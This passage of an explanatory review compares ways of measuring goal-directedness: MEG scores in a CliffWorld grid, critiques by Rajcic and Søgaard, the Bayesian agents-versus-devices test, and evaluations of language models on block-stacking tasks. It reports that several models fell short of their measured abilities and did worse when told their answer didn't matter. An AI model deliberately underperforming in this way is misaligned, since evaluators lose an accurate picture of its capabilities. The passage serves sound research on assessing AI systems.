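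The first experiment used policies that take an optimal action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise act at random. The scores, presumably in nats, were:

| ε | Known utility | Unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 17.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Both scores fall towards zero as the policy becomes more random, as they should. The slight rise in the known-utility score at the end would make sense if ε is the probability of choosing one of the three moves other than the best one. Choices would then be uniform at ε = 0.75, and at 0.9 the agent would choose the best move less often than chance.

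The gap between the columns is more surprising, since at ε = 0.1 the true reward gives less than a tenth of the saving that the neural network gives. This is probably because the known-utility score depends only on total reward. A random step next to a cliff loses a lot of reward, even if the agent's moves remain easy to predict.

In the second experiment, the agent was always optimal, but the goal region covered between one and four squares.

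| Goal squares | Known utility | Unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

An easier goal generally gives a lower score, because more policies do well on it and success is weaker evidence of a goal, though the score rises slightly from three goal squares to four. The unknown-utility score stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, so a utility that rewards only those squares predicts its behavior better than the true reward does.

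With one goal square, the unknown-utility score should be at least 37.8, because the true reward is itself a function of the square. The average of 34.3 means the search usually missed the best utility, even in a world with 40 squares.

### Goals that fit too well

The measure is only informative if the observer restricts the candidate utilities. For example, a driver who always takes the main road maximises the utility "takes the main road". MacDermott and colleagues point out that every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for some utility defined over its own actions, so it would be pointless to measure a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces. For policies with some randomness, the earlier formula for a reward that fits any policy similarly implies that, with unrestricted rewards, MEG equals the log-loss saved by knowing the policy itself.

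The proposed remedy is to define utilities over other variables, such as states. This doesn't help much if the states record the actions, as they do when each road leads to a different place.

"Measuring Goal-Directedness" mentions penalising complex utilities as an alternative, but MEG does not penalise them. For the driver with a timetable of 1,000 randomly chosen roads, a utility that rewards following the timetable saves 1,000 bits but takes about as many to describe, so a two-part code would give no net saving. Dennett makes a similar point about giving each picture its own name. The names would have to be long to distinguish all possible pictures, so they are not the very short descriptions they seem to be.

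In CliffWorld, describing a utility over 40 squares at two bits per square would take 80 bits. The best utilities save about 50 bits per run, so the savings would exceed the length of the description after two runs. Counting the description length would matter much more for a large network fitted to a short record.

The opposite error is to leave out the variable that the system's goal depends on, which makes the score misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat MEG as the evidence of goal-directedness that a set of variables provides, and warn that a system may have goals even when this evidence is missing.

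Scores also depend on which situations the system meets. For example, two mice might differ only in which room they enter first. One room offers 100 successive two-way choices, each with cheese on one side, and the other contains no cheese. Both mice would always find the cheese in the room with cheese, but only one goes there. It scores 101 bits and the other scores about 1, although they would behave identically in every situation after the first.

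A related problem is accidental success. *Discovering Agents* describes a rock that happens to be the best size for reducing the flow of water through a pipe, but would not adapt if the pipe were wider. A fixed set of situations may never include a wider pipe, and the reader who found the faulty proof objected to MEG partly for this reason. MacDermott and colleagues suggest measuring goal-directedness under deliberate changes to the environment, but leave this for future work.

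### Is goal-directedness objective?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no measure of this kind can be objective, because it shows only how well a formal model fits a system. The paper supports this with variations on the mouse example, some more persuasive than others.

In one example, there is no cheese, so wandering at random is as good a way to get it as any other. They conclude that the definition makes any agent goal-directed towards whatever it can't influence. They acknowledge that MEG is zero here, but reply that zero is also the highest possible score, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. This is a weak objection to a measure in bits, because a score of zero means that the goal doesn't help to predict the mouse, which is correct for all of these behaviours.

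In another case, the cheese becomes a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard think the result depends on what it means to affect a utility. But every policy has the same expected utility, and that alone makes the score zero again.

Their two-mice example raises a more practical difficulty. Each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, which creates a loop that MEG's causal diagrams don't allow. An observer could score each mouse by treating the other's current policy as part of its environment, but the scores may change as soon as either mouse adapts. Rajcic and Søgaard note that methods from game theory can handle the loop, but that the computation required grows exponentially.

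A mouse that runs to the cheese may want cheese, this particular piece of cheese, something yellow or relief from hunger. If these goals predict the same moves, MEG gives them all the same score. The observer can separate some of them by offering the mouse a choice between cheese and another food, but any such experiment will leave other distinctions untested. The same ambiguity prevents inverse reinforcement learning from recovering a unique reward.

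Whether this makes the measure subjective depends on what "subjective" means. *True Believers* already holds that beliefs are objective but can be discerned only by someone who adopts the right predictive strategy. Observers who agree on the environment, the variables and the candidate utilities will compute the same MEG, just as they would agree on a speed after choosing a frame of reference. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) makes this comparison and argues that every judgement of whether something is an agent depends on such choices. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override of AI systems, counts it as an advantage that the measure makes the interpretation explicit and relative to stated goals.

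Rajcic and Søgaard accept that these measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and use them in suitable settings. They would prefer to observe how goal-directed behaviour develops in simulations with several agents, but researchers would still have to decide which behaviour in the simulations counts as goal-directed.

### Agent or device?

MEG compares a goal with uniform guessing, but a simple reflex can also beat uniform guessing. Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare the two explanations directly. An "agent" pursues a goal, and a "device" responds to its inputs according to a fixed table. Their method starts with equal odds and uses Bayes' rule to find the probability that the system is an agent:

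P(agent | actions) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device),

where each M is the average probability that one class of models gives to the observed actions.

In their tests, a triangle moved around a grid containing four coloured balloons. The agent models headed for one of the balloons but took a non-optimal step with probability ε, averaged over all values of ε. The device models chose each move from the last move and the type of square in front. The log-losses in nats were:

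| Behaviour | Device | Agent | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turns whenever it faces a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

The comparison is useful for cases like the wall-follower. The simple rule "turn right at a wall" predicts its moves well, although one could also say that it wants to avoid walls. A triangle that changed its target halfway looked like a device until Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to switch goals, which cut the agent models' log-loss from 92.1 to 30.3.

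The test works less well for random movement. It gives a 92% probability that the triangle is a device, but uniform guessing would have a log-loss of only 138.6, so neither explanation predicts the movement well. MEG would correctly give a score of about zero.

Unlike MEG, the Bayesian method adds a penalty for specifying a goal. With four equally likely balloons, specifying one adds at most log 4 = 1.39 nats to the log-loss, and a larger set of goals would add more. The result also depends on the set of devices. If it included all computer programs, some of them would plan towards goals, so any agent would also count as a device with a moderately longer description. Orseau and colleagues suggest favouring programs that run quickly to preserve the distinction between agents and devices.

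### Separating effort from ability

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that earlier measures, including MEG, confuse goal-directedness with ability. For a known utility, the objection is correct, since MEG depends only on expected utility. They instead measure how far a system uses the abilities it has:

GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of abilities − random performance).

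Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random choices give 15 cm on average, and the model's measuring skill would allow 17 cm. If the model achieves 16 cm, its score is 0.5.

With this adjustment, the commuter who believes that the detour is usually blocked scores 0.96, instead of having a MEG close to zero. A driver who chooses at random is on time on 37.5% of mornings, one who never takes the detour can manage 50%, and this commuter manages 49.5%. But this assumes that the false belief is a limit on ability. If the commuter could easily have checked the detour, the best possible figure would be 100% and the score would fall to 0.19.

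Everitt and colleagues tested eight language models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, all long since superseded. The tasks involved measuring blocks with a noisy instrument, planning two towers of similar height and building them. The researchers estimated what each model could do by testing it on each part of the task separately and simulating the result of combining those skills.

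Most models fell short of their abilities, especially in gathering information. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was only part of a larger task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo built towers almost perfectly when that was all they had to do, but did no better than the others when they also had to plan. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance, though not to the level its abilities allowed. Telling it that its answer didn't matter worsened its performance.

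The models ranked in much the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the score measures something stable. However, all the tasks came from one block-stacking environment. The method also assumes that a model performs as well as it can on the short tests and that combining the parts takes no further skill. The score measures pursuit of the goal in the prompt, so a model trained to keep its answers short might score badly while pursuing brevity very effectively.

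Another approach is to infer a system's beliefs from its internal activity. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked the language model GPT-OSS-20B to navigate grids and trained a small network to reconstruct the model's map of each grid from its internal activity. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed map, so some apparent failures to pursue the goal may have come from an inaccurate map.

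This percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how often a wrong move would look right on an inaccurate map by chance. Overall, 86.9% of the model's moves were optimal on the real grid, compared with 82.5% on the reconstructed one. Arghal and colleagues suggest that this is because their reconstruction picks a single position for the agent and the goal, while the model's own representation is blurred. When they allowed several likely positions, the maps accounted for more moves than the real grid did, though this also makes it easier for a move to count as correct.
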